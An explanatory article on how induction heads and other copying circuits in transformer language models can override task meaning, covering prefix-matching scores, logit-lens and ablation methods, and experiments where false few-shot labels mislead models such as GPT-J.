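# When copying circuits override task meaning in language models

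## How a language model copies from its context

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It bases these predictions on what it learned in training and on the prompt. For example, a name that has appeared once in the prompt will probably appear again, and a list tends to continue as it began. Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, form components during training that find earlier text resembling the current text and repeat what followed it. The best known are induction heads. This copying usually helps, but it does harm when the repeated text is wrong for the question and the model would otherwise have answered correctly.

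Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) give a short example in *Llama See, Llama Do*. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, confidently completes the sentence "Greece is located on the continent of" with "Europe", but adding the word "Asia" before the sentence makes "Asia" a more likely completion. The size of this effect varies considerably, and it doesn't always change the answer. On a set of questions about countries and their capitals, a misleading city rose far up the model's ranking of next words, but the right capital still ranked first on average.

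### Tokens, heads and the residual stream

Models read tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of words and word pieces. Llama-3.1-8B reads "Abuja", the capital of Nigeria, in pieces, starting with "Abu".

For each token position the network keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The list starts as an encoding of the token itself, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads add information that they fetch from other positions, almost always earlier ones. MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) work on one position at a time and transform what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on such internal workings, write the result as a plain sum, leaving out a rescaling step:

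stream after layer ℓ = token encoding + all attention outputs and MLP outputs from layers 1 to ℓ

Because it is a sum, a researcher can take out one term and see what the rest of the network does without it.

An attention head has two halves. One half decides where to read. The current position issues a query, every position up to and including the current one offers a key, and the head compares them:

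attention weights = softmax(query · keys / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax is a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The other half determines what the head writes. It mixes the values from each position in proportion to the weights and adds the mixture to the current position's stream. The two halves use separate parameters, so a head can attend to the same position as a copying head but do something other than copy.

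After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A token that leads another by one logit is about 2.7 times as likely, and a token that leads by three logits is about 20 times as likely.

In-context learning is doing a task from examples or other text in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Copying is one way to do this, and researchers disagree about how much in-context learning relies on it.

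### The induction circuit on five tokens

*What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) traces the copying mechanism on the sequence "a b c a b", where a model that detects the repetition should predict "c". The mechanism requires two attention heads in different layers.

The earlier one is a previous-token head. At every position it attends one place back and writes the identity of that token into the current stream. After it has run, each position carries a mark as well as its own token:

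| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | c | a | b |
| Mark: "preceded by" | – | a | b | c | a |

The later head is the induction head. At position 5, its query matches any position whose previous token is "b". Its keys come from the marks, regardless of the tokens at those positions. Only position 3 matches, so the head attends there, reads the token "c", and writes a vector into position 5 that raises the logit of "c".

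One head could not do this alone. A head computes its attention from what the two positions contain, and position 3 contains no information about its neighbour until an earlier head puts it there. In the 127-million-parameter model that Fittschen and colleagues studied, removing both previous-token heads reduced the share of attention that one induction head gave to the right position from 0.70 to 0.01.

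Nothing in the circuit depends on what the tokens mean. Fittschen and colleagues showed this by writing such a circuit by hand into an otherwise random network, using a few statistics measured on a trained model but none of its weights. They then trained the network on 30 million words of English and measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Starting with the hand-built circuit helped about as much as starting with the full body of the trained model, which had already been trained on 100 million words. The perplexities were 70.5 and 70.9, compared with 88.4 from a random start.

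The hand-built version matches one preceding token and copies one token, so it accounts for little beyond exact short repeats. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of a different wiring in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In this wiring, the first head passes along the position of the earlier "b", and the induction head then attends to the next position.

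### Scoring a head for prefix matching

To find induction heads in a trained model, researchers feed it a string of random tokens and then the same string again. Because the tokens are random, the model can't use grammar or facts to predict the repeat. For each token in the repeat, researchers measure how much attention a head gives to the token that came right after the earlier occurrence. The average is the head's prefix-matching score.

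Take three random tokens, repeated once: "cup rain nine cup rain nine". Suppose a head has these (invented) attention weights in the second half:

| Reading from | cup (1) | rain (2) | nine (3) | cup (4) | rain (5) | nine (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup (4) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | | |
| rain (5) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 | |
| nine (6) | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

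"Rain" followed the earlier "cup", so the weight that counts in the top row is 0.80. "Nine" followed "rain", which gives 0.70, and "cup" followed "nine", which gives 0.60. The score is their average, (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.70. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.21 on a string this short, so real tests use longer ones. Fittschen and colleagues repeat strings of 128 tokens, where chance is about 0.008.

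Some researchers count a head as an induction head if it scores above 0.3. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) uses this cut-off and finds 13 to 15 such heads in ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters. The cut-off is a convention, but the strongest heads score far above it. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small open models, against a chance level of roughly 0.011.

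A high prefix-matching score only shows where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues therefore also require that the head raise the logit of the token it attends to. In their larger models, a few heads scored high on prefix matching but negative on copying. These heads are closer to copy suppression, which lowers a repeated token's logit, than to induction.

### Reading early answers and removing parts

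Two methods recur in research on copying errors. The logit lens applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as though the network stopped there:

logits at layer ℓ = final matrix × stream after layer ℓ

Applying the lens at every layer gives a running record of the model's provisional answer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model reads A B C A B, and the token C may enter the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and rank first by the end. The lens is appealing for studying copying errors because it might show the right answer ranking first at one layer and then falling behind. But middle layers may hold information in a form that the final matrix decodes poorly, and later layers don't necessarily use a token that the lens can decode. The lens therefore gives correlational evidence about where to look for a cause.

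Ablation gets at causes. A researcher removes one component's contribution, reruns the model and compares the output. Zero ablation replaces the contribution with zeros; mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output. The difference sounds technical and can reverse a conclusion. In the model of Fittschen and colleagues, the MLP in the earliest layer adds, among other things, one constant vector at every position, and the previous-token heads rely on that constant to attend by position alone. When the researchers zeroed this MLP, the prefix-matching score of an induction head further up fell from 0.70 to 0.03. When they put the MLP's average output in its place, the score was 0.80. Judging by the zero ablation, one would think that the MLP's work on individual tokens was essential for finding the match, when the heads needed only the constant. (The model's error on copying did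 rise somewhat under mean ablation, from 6.2 to 7.8, so not everything survived. Under zero ablation it rose to 11.5.)

Ablation can also miss heads that matter, because several heads in a network can do the same job. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers to label an image by matching it to one of two labelled examples earlier in the sequence. Several induction heads formed. Accuracy stayed at around 98 per cent when the strongest head was removed, and removing any other single head made almost no difference. Yet accuracy was also about 98 per cent when the strongest head was the only one left on in its layer. Removing one head at a time would have made nearly all of them look useless, although many could do a good part of the job alone. This is a reason to remove copying heads in groups, and to be cautious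 about ruling out a head because the model still performs well without it.

Researchers must also choose whether to let later attention patterns change when they remove a head, since the head may have affected both where later heads attend and what they read. In their main ablation results, Olsson and colleagues hold those patterns fixed at their original values, which isolates the content the head passes on.

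### Induction heads and in-context learning in training

The main evidence that induction heads matter comes from Olsson and colleagues, who followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, with prediction error in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of surprise. Early in training, the advantage was under 0.15 nats. Between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it jumped to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. In the same window, prefix-matching scores rose sharply for some heads. One-layer models, which cannot build the two-head circuit, showed neither change.

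Induction heads and the jump in in-context learning might appear together because of a common cause, so the researchers also changed the architecture. They let every attention head blend each position's key with the previous position's key, which made a separate previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models with this change formed induction heads and showed the jump in in-context learning, and two-layer models did both earlier than usual. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads after training removed almost all of the measured in-context learning.

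During the jump, the models got better at finishing "Dursleys" in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a name the text repeats, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter". Both earlier instances of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley", and the models now predicted a "D". The two changes happened at the same time and seem to come from the same rule, since copying what followed the last "Mrs" is a reasonable guess that is wrong here.

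Olsson and colleagues have thinner evidence for large models, the biggest of which had 13 billion parameters. They had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each full-scale model's training, compared with 200 for each small model, so a coincidence in timing is weaker evidence. They ran no ablations on the full-scale models, and their architectural experiment covered only models of one and two layers. They describe the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but as moderate and correlational in large ones. As a rival explanation, they suggest that a general ability to chain heads across layers may form in that window, with induction heads as just one product of it.

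Falling error along a text is also a broad measure, and much of the fall comes from plain repetition. It provides little direct evidence about few-shot learning, where a model works out a task from a handful of examples. Other components may drive few-shot learning, such as function vector heads, whose output carries a compact representation of the task. A cautious reading is that induction heads contribute in models of all sizes, but how much they contribute in large models was still an open question in 2022.

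### Three kinds of copying

"Copying" covers at least three different processes, and they differ in what sets them off.

Literal copying needs the same token to occur twice. The circuit that continues "a b c a b" with "c" copies this way, and so does a model that predicts "Dursley" after "Mrs" because "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in the text.

In copying by similarity, which Olsson and colleagues describe as a fuzzy version of the same rule, the model finds something like the present text and predicts something like what came after it. They tested a head in their 13-billion-parameter model on lines such as "April fish: 0" and "grey bird: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish", which has the same structure, rather than to "grey bird", which shares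 a word. Across similar problems, it put about 65 per cent of its attention on lines of the right category. Another head tracked matching words between a sentence and its translation. Both heads also scored high on the random-token test, 0.94 and 0.85, so they are induction heads by the strict definition, and the same head can match identical tokens in one text and similar meanings in another.

The remaining kind of copying is a general boost to any token already seen, and it needs no trigger. Niu and colleagues call it contextual entrainment. When they put a random word, "Promotion", in front of a question about the colour of mangoes, the model gave "Promotion" a higher logit as an answer. Across their prompts, such tokens typically started with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and became 10 to 100 times as likely. The word "Asia" in front of the sentence about Greece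 is another example, because nothing in the sentence repeats what came before "Asia".

The output alone often doesn't show which kind of copying is at work. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) includes the prompt "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The first sentence can raise the probability of "Tokyo", though the correct answer is Beijing. Literal copying would explain the increase because "Tokyo" followed the earlier "is", copying by similarity because both sentences are about a country's capital, and a general boost because "Tokyo" appears in the prompt. To separate these explanations, experimenters have to strip the prompt down (to random strings for literal copying, or a single random word for the boost) or look at what particular heads attend to.

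"Copying against meaning" describes errors from literal copying well, but it poorly describes errors from copying by similarity, because there the model uses meaning to choose the place to copy from, and the error comes from what is at that place. The phrase partly fits the general boost. The boost works on random words, but Niu and colleagues found that it is stronger for false statements than for true ones, so meaning affects its strength.

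### What would count as copying overriding meaning

Showing that copying has overridden meaning requires evidence that the model gives the right answer when the misleading context is absent, that the wrong answer comes from that context, and that removing particular attention heads shifts the output back towards the right answer.

Zheng and Shi have a set of measurements that come close to this. They take the margin M, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the distractor, on a clean prompt ("The capital of China is") and on one with the misleading sentence in front:

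drop D = M(clean) − M(misleading)

recovery R = [M(misleading, heads removed) − M(misleading)] / D

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing leads Tokyo by 4 logits on the clean prompt and trails by 1 when the sentence about Japan comes first, a drop of 5. If removing a set of heads brings the margin back up to 3, it restores 4 of the 5 logits, so the recovery is 0.8. The analysis includes only cases where the clean prompt favours the right answer and the drop is at least 0.5, which ensures that the right answer was available to the model.

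However, their filter also admits cases that are not full overrides. A case passes if the margin falls from 4 to 1, even though the model would still answer "Beijing". In a full override, the margin falls below zero. Much of the published evidence on distraction concerns shrinking margins, so it is weaker evidence about wrong answers than it may seem.

A failure counts as copying only if the wrong answer comes from the context, which excludes some real failures. Irrelevant text can also weaken the right answer without promoting any of its own words, which is distraction rather than copying. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) ranks heads by how much irrelevant context, acting through each head, lowers support for the right answer. None of its twenty top-ranked heads were in the set that other researchers had linked to the boosting of seen tokens.

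Removing heads shows little about their role unless removing other heads doesn't have the same effect. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) includes this control. Switching off 2 to 4 per cent of heads, chosen because they contribute to entrainment across many kinds of question, lowered the average measure of entrainment from 2.02 to 1.11, while switching off the same number at random left it at 2.01. Switching off the chosen heads must also leave the model's other abilities intact, and in that study accuracy without any misleading context fell by 2.3 points on average. Recovery can exceed 1, which means that the intervention raises the model's preference for the right answer by more than the misleading sentence had lowered it. Zheng and Shi report such values and treat them as the size of an intervention's effect, since heads that produce them must have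 been doing something besides passing on the distractor.

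## False labels in few-shot examples and the heads that copy them

Few-shot prompts are convenient for studying copying errors because the experimenter can make the labels wrong on purpose. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, did this across many tasks and traced part of the error to five attention heads in one open model. Because language models of that time already classified many texts well without examples, the researchers conjectured that a model given falsely labeled examples still computes the right answer at some layer and then outputs the copied one.

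### Swapping the labels

Each prompt contains demonstrations, such as a film review followed by "Positive", and then a new input for the model to label. In the control condition, every label is correct. In the main test condition, permuted labels, one rule reassigns the labels throughout the prompt, so that every positive review is labeled "Negative", for example. With three or more classes, the rule shifts the labels in a cycle, so all inputs of one class share the same wrong label.

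Halawi and colleagues used 14 text-classification datasets covering sentiment, hate speech, stances on atheism and feminism, paraphrases, inference between sentences, and topics. They added a toy dataset called Unnatural, in which the model classifies things like onions, hockey and horses as plants/vegetables, sports or animals. They tested eleven models with between 410 million and 20 billion parameters, three of them tuned to follow instructions. For each model and dataset they drew 1,000 prompts, with up to 40 demonstrations (20 for GPT2-XL, which accepts less text). Their most detailed results concern GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

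Raw accuracy is a noisy measure because models often lean towards one label whatever the input. On one paraphrase dataset, the model tended to give "True" a higher probability than "False" even for pairs that weren't paraphrases. The researchers therefore measured calibrated accuracy, which in a two-class task counts an answer as correct if the right label's probability is above that label's median over the dataset. If the median for "True" is 0.7, a paraphrase that gets 0.8 for "True" counts as correct, and one that gets 0.6 counts as an error, even though "True" is still the more likely label. Calibrated accuracy measures how well the model separates the classes, which differs slightly from how often it would print the right word. Without calibration, the results for GPT-J were noisier, but the main pattern still appeared on a majority of datasets.

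With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's calibrated accuracy was 28 points lower with permuted labels than with correct ones. It was 15 points lower when each label was random, and 12 points lower when half the labels were correct and half permuted. On most datasets, the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels tended to widen as the number of demonstrations grew.

A loss of accuracy could also mean that false labels make the model answer at random. Two-class tasks can't test this, since the only wrong answer is the permuted label. On the nine datasets with more than two classes, the researchers counted how often GPT-J chose the permuted label and divided that by the rate expected from random guessing. This ratio rose steadily with the number of demonstrations and had doubled by the fortieth. A model answering at random would have spread its errors over the other labels as well.

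### The layer where accuracy splits

The researchers then applied the logit lens at every layer and measured the accuracy of each provisional answer. With correct labels, accuracy tended to rise with depth. With permuted labels, it was similar through the early layers and then fell. They call the point where the two curves diverge the critical layer, defined as the first layer where the gap reaches half its final size. The curves diverged between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J on all but two datasets, at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B, and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B.

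Under permuted labels, the later layers made the answer worse. Halawi and colleagues call this overthinking, a term from earlier research on stopping networks early. Reading GPT-J's answer after layer 16 gave better accuracy than running the full model on 15 of 16 datasets, two of them toy tasks. For Llama-2-7B, stopping after layer 19 improved accuracy on all 16. The models that benefited least, including Pythia-12B, improved on 11. The best exit layer found varies widely between models, from layer 5 in Pythia-6.9B to layer 36 in GPT2-XL, so using early stopping as a remedy would require finding the right layer for each model.

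The label words also matter. On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, the researchers tried 15 prompt formats. Ten showed the rise and fall in accuracy, four did not, and one gave poor accuracy under both correct and permuted labels. All ten that showed it use labels that name a judgement, such as "positive" or "bad". The four exceptions use "Yes" and "No", "True" and "False", or star ratings of 0 and 5. This suggests that middle layers give a good provisional answer mainly when the ordinary meaning of the label word fits the input. Consistent with this, early exits did no better than chance in a test with the arbitrary labels "A" and "B". Halawi and colleagues take this result as evidence that the models do more than learn a relabelling.

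The researchers set groups of late components to zero to find out which ones lowered accuracy. The table gives average calibrated accuracy in per cent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

| Model and labels | Full model | Late heads removed | Late MLPs removed | Late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, permuted | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-J, correct | 65.5 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
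| GPT2-XL, permuted | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT2-XL, correct | 54.2 | 54.1 | 52.5 | 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX, permuted | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |
| GPT-NeoX, correct | 61.7 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 62.2 |

In GPT-J, removing the attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy under false labels by ten points and lowered it by one point under correct labels. Removing the MLPs from the same layers changed almost nothing. The harm in this model therefore came from information that late heads retrieved from the demonstrations. GPT2-XL showed the same pattern more weakly. In GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three, removing late heads did not help, possibly because the researchers removed only those after layer 32. An early exit after layer 27 had beaten the full model on 14 of 16 datasets. The evidence that late attention heads cause the harm is much stronger for GPT-J than for the other two models.

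### Scoring a head by class

Halawi and colleagues next looked for individual heads behind the effect. They defined a false induction head by three properties. It attends to the labels of earlier demonstrations, it prefers the labels of inputs in the same class as the query, and it raises the probability of the labels it attends to. Their class-conditional prefix-matching score measures the first two together:

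score = (attention to labels of same-class inputs) − (attention to labels of other-class inputs) / (number of labels − 1)

Each bracket sums over all the demonstrations, and the attention is from the query to the label. The division compensates for the number of other classes. With three labels, for example, two classes contribute to the second sum, so the formula halves it.

In this invented example, the prompt swaps the labels "vegetable" and "sport", and the query is "beet". The table shows how much attention two imaginary heads give to each label; the rest goes to other tokens.

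| Demonstration | tomato: sport | hockey: vegetable | garlic: sport | tennis: vegetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same class as "beet"? | yes | no | yes | no |
| Head A | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Head B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Head A scores (0.40 + 0.30) − (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.60. Most of its attention goes to the label "sport", which is the wrong answer for a beet. Head B also puts 0.80 of its attention on labels, but splits it evenly between the two classes, so it scores 0.40 − 0.40 = 0. A head that attended only to the words "tomato" and "garlic" would also score 0, because the formula counts only attention to labels.

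The ordinary prefix-matching score requires an exact repeat of a token, but "beet" has not occurred before. Head A copies by similarity instead, and it can pick out the right demonstrations only if the network has already represented beets, tomatoes and garlic as the same kind of thing. The formula also does not depend on whether the labels are true. If the demonstrations were correct and Head A kept the same attention pattern, it would copy "vegetable" and help the model, so "false" in "false induction head" describes the prompt better than it describes the head.

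The researchers calculated the score on Unnatural, using prompts with wrong labels. In GPT2-XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, the scores were low in the early layers and rose around the critical layer. The researchers suggest that late heads can use complex features of the demonstrations that earlier layers haven't yet computed, such as whether a label is correct. The rise in scores is consistent with this explanation but isn't a test of it.

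### Removing five heads

For a causal test, Halawi and colleagues took the five GPT-J heads with the highest scores, about 1 per cent of all its heads, and set their outputs to zero. They measured how far this narrowed the gap between accuracy under correct labels and accuracy under permuted labels:

gap reduction = (gap before − gap after) / gap before

Suppose accuracy is 70 per cent with correct labels and 40 per cent with permuted ones, a gap of 30 points. If removing the heads changes these to 69 and 51 per cent, the gap shrinks to 18 points, a reduction of 40 per cent. A negative reduction means the gap has widened.

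Removing the chosen heads reduced the gap between accuracy under correct and false labels by an average of 38.9 per cent across the 14 datasets. Accuracy under correct labels fell by only about 1.3 points, so most of the narrowing came from better answers to the misleading prompts. Removing five random heads barely improved accuracy under false labels. The researchers had chosen the heads using only Unnatural, a dataset that involves sorting vegetables and sports, so the result also shows that these heads affect judgements about film reviews and news articles. Removing every attention head after layer 16 cut GPT-J's average gap from 28.1 to 16.9 points, or by 40 per cent. The two percentages are averaged differently, but they suggest that a few heads cause most of the accuracy loss from late attention in this model.

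To test the third property, that these heads promote the labels they read, the researchers applied the logit lens to each head's output alone and subtracted the rise in the correct label's logit from the rise in the permuted label's. On Unnatural, the five heads averaged 6.5, while 100 random draws of five heads averaged −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. This difference is far too large to be due to chance. However, 6.5 isn't the number of logits each head adds to the final answer, because the method normalises each head's output as though it were the entire residual stream, which magnifies a small contribution.

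The heads mattered less when the false labels were inconsistent. Removing them narrowed the gap by an average of 15 per cent with half the labels permuted, and by 31 per cent with random labels. Results varied widely by dataset. On a poetry dataset with half the labels permuted, removing the heads narrowed the gap by 66 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for removing random heads. On SICK, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, removing the five heads widened the gap by 20 per cent. On Ethos, a hate-speech dataset, it widened the gap by 5 per cent, while removing random heads narrowed it by 7 per cent. Removing the five heads did not help on Ethos with random labels either.

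Some of this scatter is probably noise, because even a small change in accuracy can be a large percentage of a small gap. On MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, removing the five heads reduced the gap under random labels by 116 per cent, which means that accuracy ended up higher with random labels than with correct ones. Removing random heads reduced it by 47 per cent. Noise can also distort the control averages. With half the labels permuted, removing random heads appears to widen the gap by about 17 per cent on average, which makes the chosen heads look very good by comparison. But most of that figure comes from a single dataset, on which removing random heads roughly tripled the gap. The main setting, with all labels permuted, gives a more trustworthy result because its gaps are larger.

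### How much the five heads explain

About 61 per cent of the gap remained after the removal, partly because five heads are too few. On Unnatural, accuracy kept improving as the researchers removed 15, 35 and then 75 of the highest-scoring heads, although they had also used Unnatural to pick those heads. Other heads may also take over when some are missing, as in the small networks of Singh and colleagues. Halawi and colleagues add that zero ablation itself may lower accuracy, by putting the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, and suggest mean ablation instead.

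The gap compares false demonstrations with correct ones, and correct demonstrations usually improve on having none. Some of the 28 points in GPT-J therefore reflect the missing benefit of correct demonstrations rather than harm from false labels. The layer-by-layer curves are better evidence of harm, because accuracy under false labels first rises and then drops. But the harm isn't specific to false labels. Halawi and colleagues report that exiting at the critical layer also improved accuracy on most datasets when the demonstrations were correct, so late layers seem to lower accuracy somewhat in few-shot classification even without false labels.

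The five ablated heads all belong to GPT-J, the model with the strongest overthinking, although eleven models showed overthinking and three had rising scores around the critical layer. The result is good evidence that heads of this kind cause a substantial share of GPT-J's errors. It is much weaker evidence about language models in general, particularly because GPT-NeoX improved so little when its late heads were removed.

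The phrase "copying against meaning" only partly describes these heads, as with other copying by similarity, because a head that couldn't tell vegetables from sports would score zero. In this experiment, a model that distinguishes the categories better could copy the false labels more reliably.

### Tests on newer models

The layer result has held up in later models. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, found overthinking on eight few-shot tasks, all of which Halawi and colleagues had also used. They tested Llama-2-7B, the newer Llama-3-8B, and a version of each whose extra training improves the representations in middle layers. Those versions help to guard against misreadings by the logit lens. (Halawi and colleagues mention another check of this kind: Belrose and colleagues, using a version of the lens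 with a trained translator for each layer, saw overthinking in further models.)

Wynn and colleagues turned the finding into a safeguard. Their system stops at the first layer where the leading label's probability passes a threshold. If no layer passes, it discards the demonstrations and answers without them. On most datasets, stopping early beat the full model under false demonstrations across a broad range of thresholds. Some of these thresholds lost at most 5 per cent of the accuracy gained from correct demonstrations. Because they stopped the model early rather than removing heads, their work replicates overthinking but adds no evidence about the role of false induction heads. Early stopping also relies on late layers being the harmful ones, but in a different test described in *Wrong Before Right* (2026), middle layers lean towards the wrong answer and late layers correct it.

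The closest later study of heads, Liu's *In-Context Fixation* (2026), has mixed results. Liu gave models eight demonstrations with the same label, then a query from another class, such as eight "cat" labels followed by a description of a dog. Accuracy was at most 12 per cent in six models with up to 8 billion parameters, compared with 51 to 86 per cent when the labels were balanced. In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens showed the right answer ahead for nearly every query at layers 9 to 11, but for none by layer 14. This resembles an extreme form of overthinking, although Liu scored only queries about the class missing from the labels, so a middle layer that favoured "dog" for every input would also have scored 100 per cent. Accuracy also dropped with balanced labels, to 49 per cent, so the repeated label alone doesn't explain what happens in the late layers.

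Liu also copied internal activations from a run on a balanced prompt into the failing run, a method called activation patching. In Pythia-1B, patching the attention output of three layers raised the probability of "dog" from 0.05 to 0.43, close to its value with balanced labels. Patching the MLP at one of those layers recovered 6 per cent of the difference, and at another it recovered nothing. So the effect came from attention here too, and patching four heads recovered 88 per cent of the difference.

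When Liu instead zeroed the heads that most directly favoured the wrong label, the failure stayed and accuracy on balanced prompts got worse. Liu's explanation is that other heads fill in for the missing ones. The difference in methods may explain part of the contrast. Patching brings in activations from a prompt whose labels include "dog", so it shows that these heads can deliver the right label when the prompt contains it. Zeroing tests whether the model needs these heads to produce the wrong label, and in this case it didn't. This result differs from the one for the five heads in GPT-J, though eight identical labels also push the model more strongly toward the wrong answer than permuted labels that vary with the class.

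Liu also argues that false induction heads can't explain what happens with varied nonsense labels. When the demonstrations used "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", models put 42 to 67 per cent of their probability on those five words and under 0.2 per cent on "dog", although there was no single label to copy. This objection is weaker than it seems. An attention head mixes what it reads from several positions, so one that attends to all the labels can raise all of them at once. The tiny probability of "dog" is also weak evidence that the labels suppressed it, because in a four-class version of the same task the right word got 0.2 per cent or less with no demonstrations.

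Much larger models still follow false examples. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,500 test items around pseudoscientific rules. Each prompt contains several worked examples that follow a false rule, a hint that the rule is something like a personal theory, and a question whose correct answer differs from the rule's. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the false rule's answer on 40 per cent of items and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 82 per cent, with four other large models in between. Some of these answers may come from treating the prompt as an exercise in applying the theory, which isn't unreasonable.

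The examples misled the models more than the stated theory did. In Qwen3 base models, removing the examples raised the share of real answers by an average of 30 percentage points, counting only replies that matched either the real or the false answer. Removing the stated theory raised it by 8 points. Larger models did no better. Between the 0.6-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions, the share of real answers fell from 27.6 to 24.1 per cent, while the score on ordinary in-context learning rose from 45 to 72.

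Li and colleagues looked for the cause in late MLP neurons of the 4-billion-parameter model. Resetting the 50 strongest candidates to the values they had without the examples shifted the margin towards the real answer by only 0.07. This is consistent with the small part MLPs played in GPT-J. The team didn't run the same search on attention heads, so the role of false induction heads in models of this generation is still unclear.

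Another experiment shows why the label-promoting check matters. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, prompted Gemma-2 9B, an open Google model, with wrong sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5. After 16 examples, the model continued the pattern correctly 86 per cent of the time, for example answering 7 to 3+3. Several late heads attended from the last equals sign to the earlier answers, much as false induction heads attend to labels. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six of these heads with their outputs on a prompt of ordinary sums, the model returned to ordinary addition with 100 per cent accuracy. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference.

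By the standard of the GPT-J experiment, this would look like the removal of a copying error, but the heads carried a rule to add one. When Ye and colleagues added the output of these heads and three weaker ones to the model's run on a prompt that only repeats numbers ("2=2", then "3="), the model shifted towards 4, which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Arithmetic separates copying from following a rule because the rule leads to a new answer each time. In classification, a head that copies the word "sport" and a head that carries the rule "call vegetables sport" both make the same token more likely.

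## Whether following false examples is copying or learning a new rule

If we call it a failure when a model follows false labels, we assume that the labels are mistakes. Suppose a prompt contains forty film reviews, with every favourable one labelled "negative" and every hostile one labelled "positive". A person might conclude that the writer has swapped the meanings of the two words, and label the next review to match. On this view, consistently swapped labels define a new task, and a capable model should learn it.

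Halawi and colleagues answer that people often make consistent mistakes. A beginner's code that always calls a function by the wrong name resembles a prompt with permuted labels, but the beginner would still want a coding model to supply the right name. The same kind of prompt can support either reading, so experimenters have to choose one. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) uses both readings in different tests. The model should give the true answer despite the examples when the labels are randomized, and the flipped answer when they are flipped.

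Whether the model is wrong to follow a label therefore depends on what the user wants. Whether it copied the label from a similar example or worked out a rule and applied it is a separate question, and accuracy alone rarely shows which it did.

### Random and flipped labels in earlier models

Early results suggested that wrong labels hardly matter. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues tested six language models on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations. Replacing the correct labels with random ones typically lowered performance by 0 to 5 points. They concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the model which labels exist, what the inputs look like and how to format an answer.

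However, random labels contain no new rule, and in a two-class task about half of them are right by chance. When every label was wrong, GPT-J's classification performance fell by nearly 10 per cent, but it was still better than with no demonstrations. Halawi and colleagues found a larger loss from random labels in the same model, but they used 40 demonstrations and a different measure of accuracy.

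That loss is hard to explain as the model learning a new task, because random labels don't define one. Removing the false induction heads recovered part of the loss, so those heads seem to do some harm even when there is no rule to follow.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) consistently flipped the labels in two-class tasks, with 16 examples per class. They scored answers against the ordinary labels, so accuracy well below 50 per cent meant that a model was following the flipped labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent, compared with the 9.7 per cent it would have scored if it had swapped every answer. Small models stayed near or above chance, and even the largest GPT-3 model fell only to about chance. Wei and colleagues describe following flipped labels as an ability that emerges with scale,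 whereas Halawi and colleagues treat it as harmful imitation.

Training models to follow instructions made them less likely to follow flipped labels. With flipped labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31 per cent, but their instruction-tuned versions did not fall below chance. The tuned models could still learn from examples, since they were better at learning the meaningless labels "Foo" and "Bar", but they were less likely to give up a word's ordinary meaning.

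Larger models also lost less accuracy than small ones when "Foo" and "Bar" replaced the usual labels. They must have used the examples to match labels to inputs, but this doesn't require an abstract rule. An attention head that attends to similar reviews and copies their label would also answer "Foo" for the right reviews.

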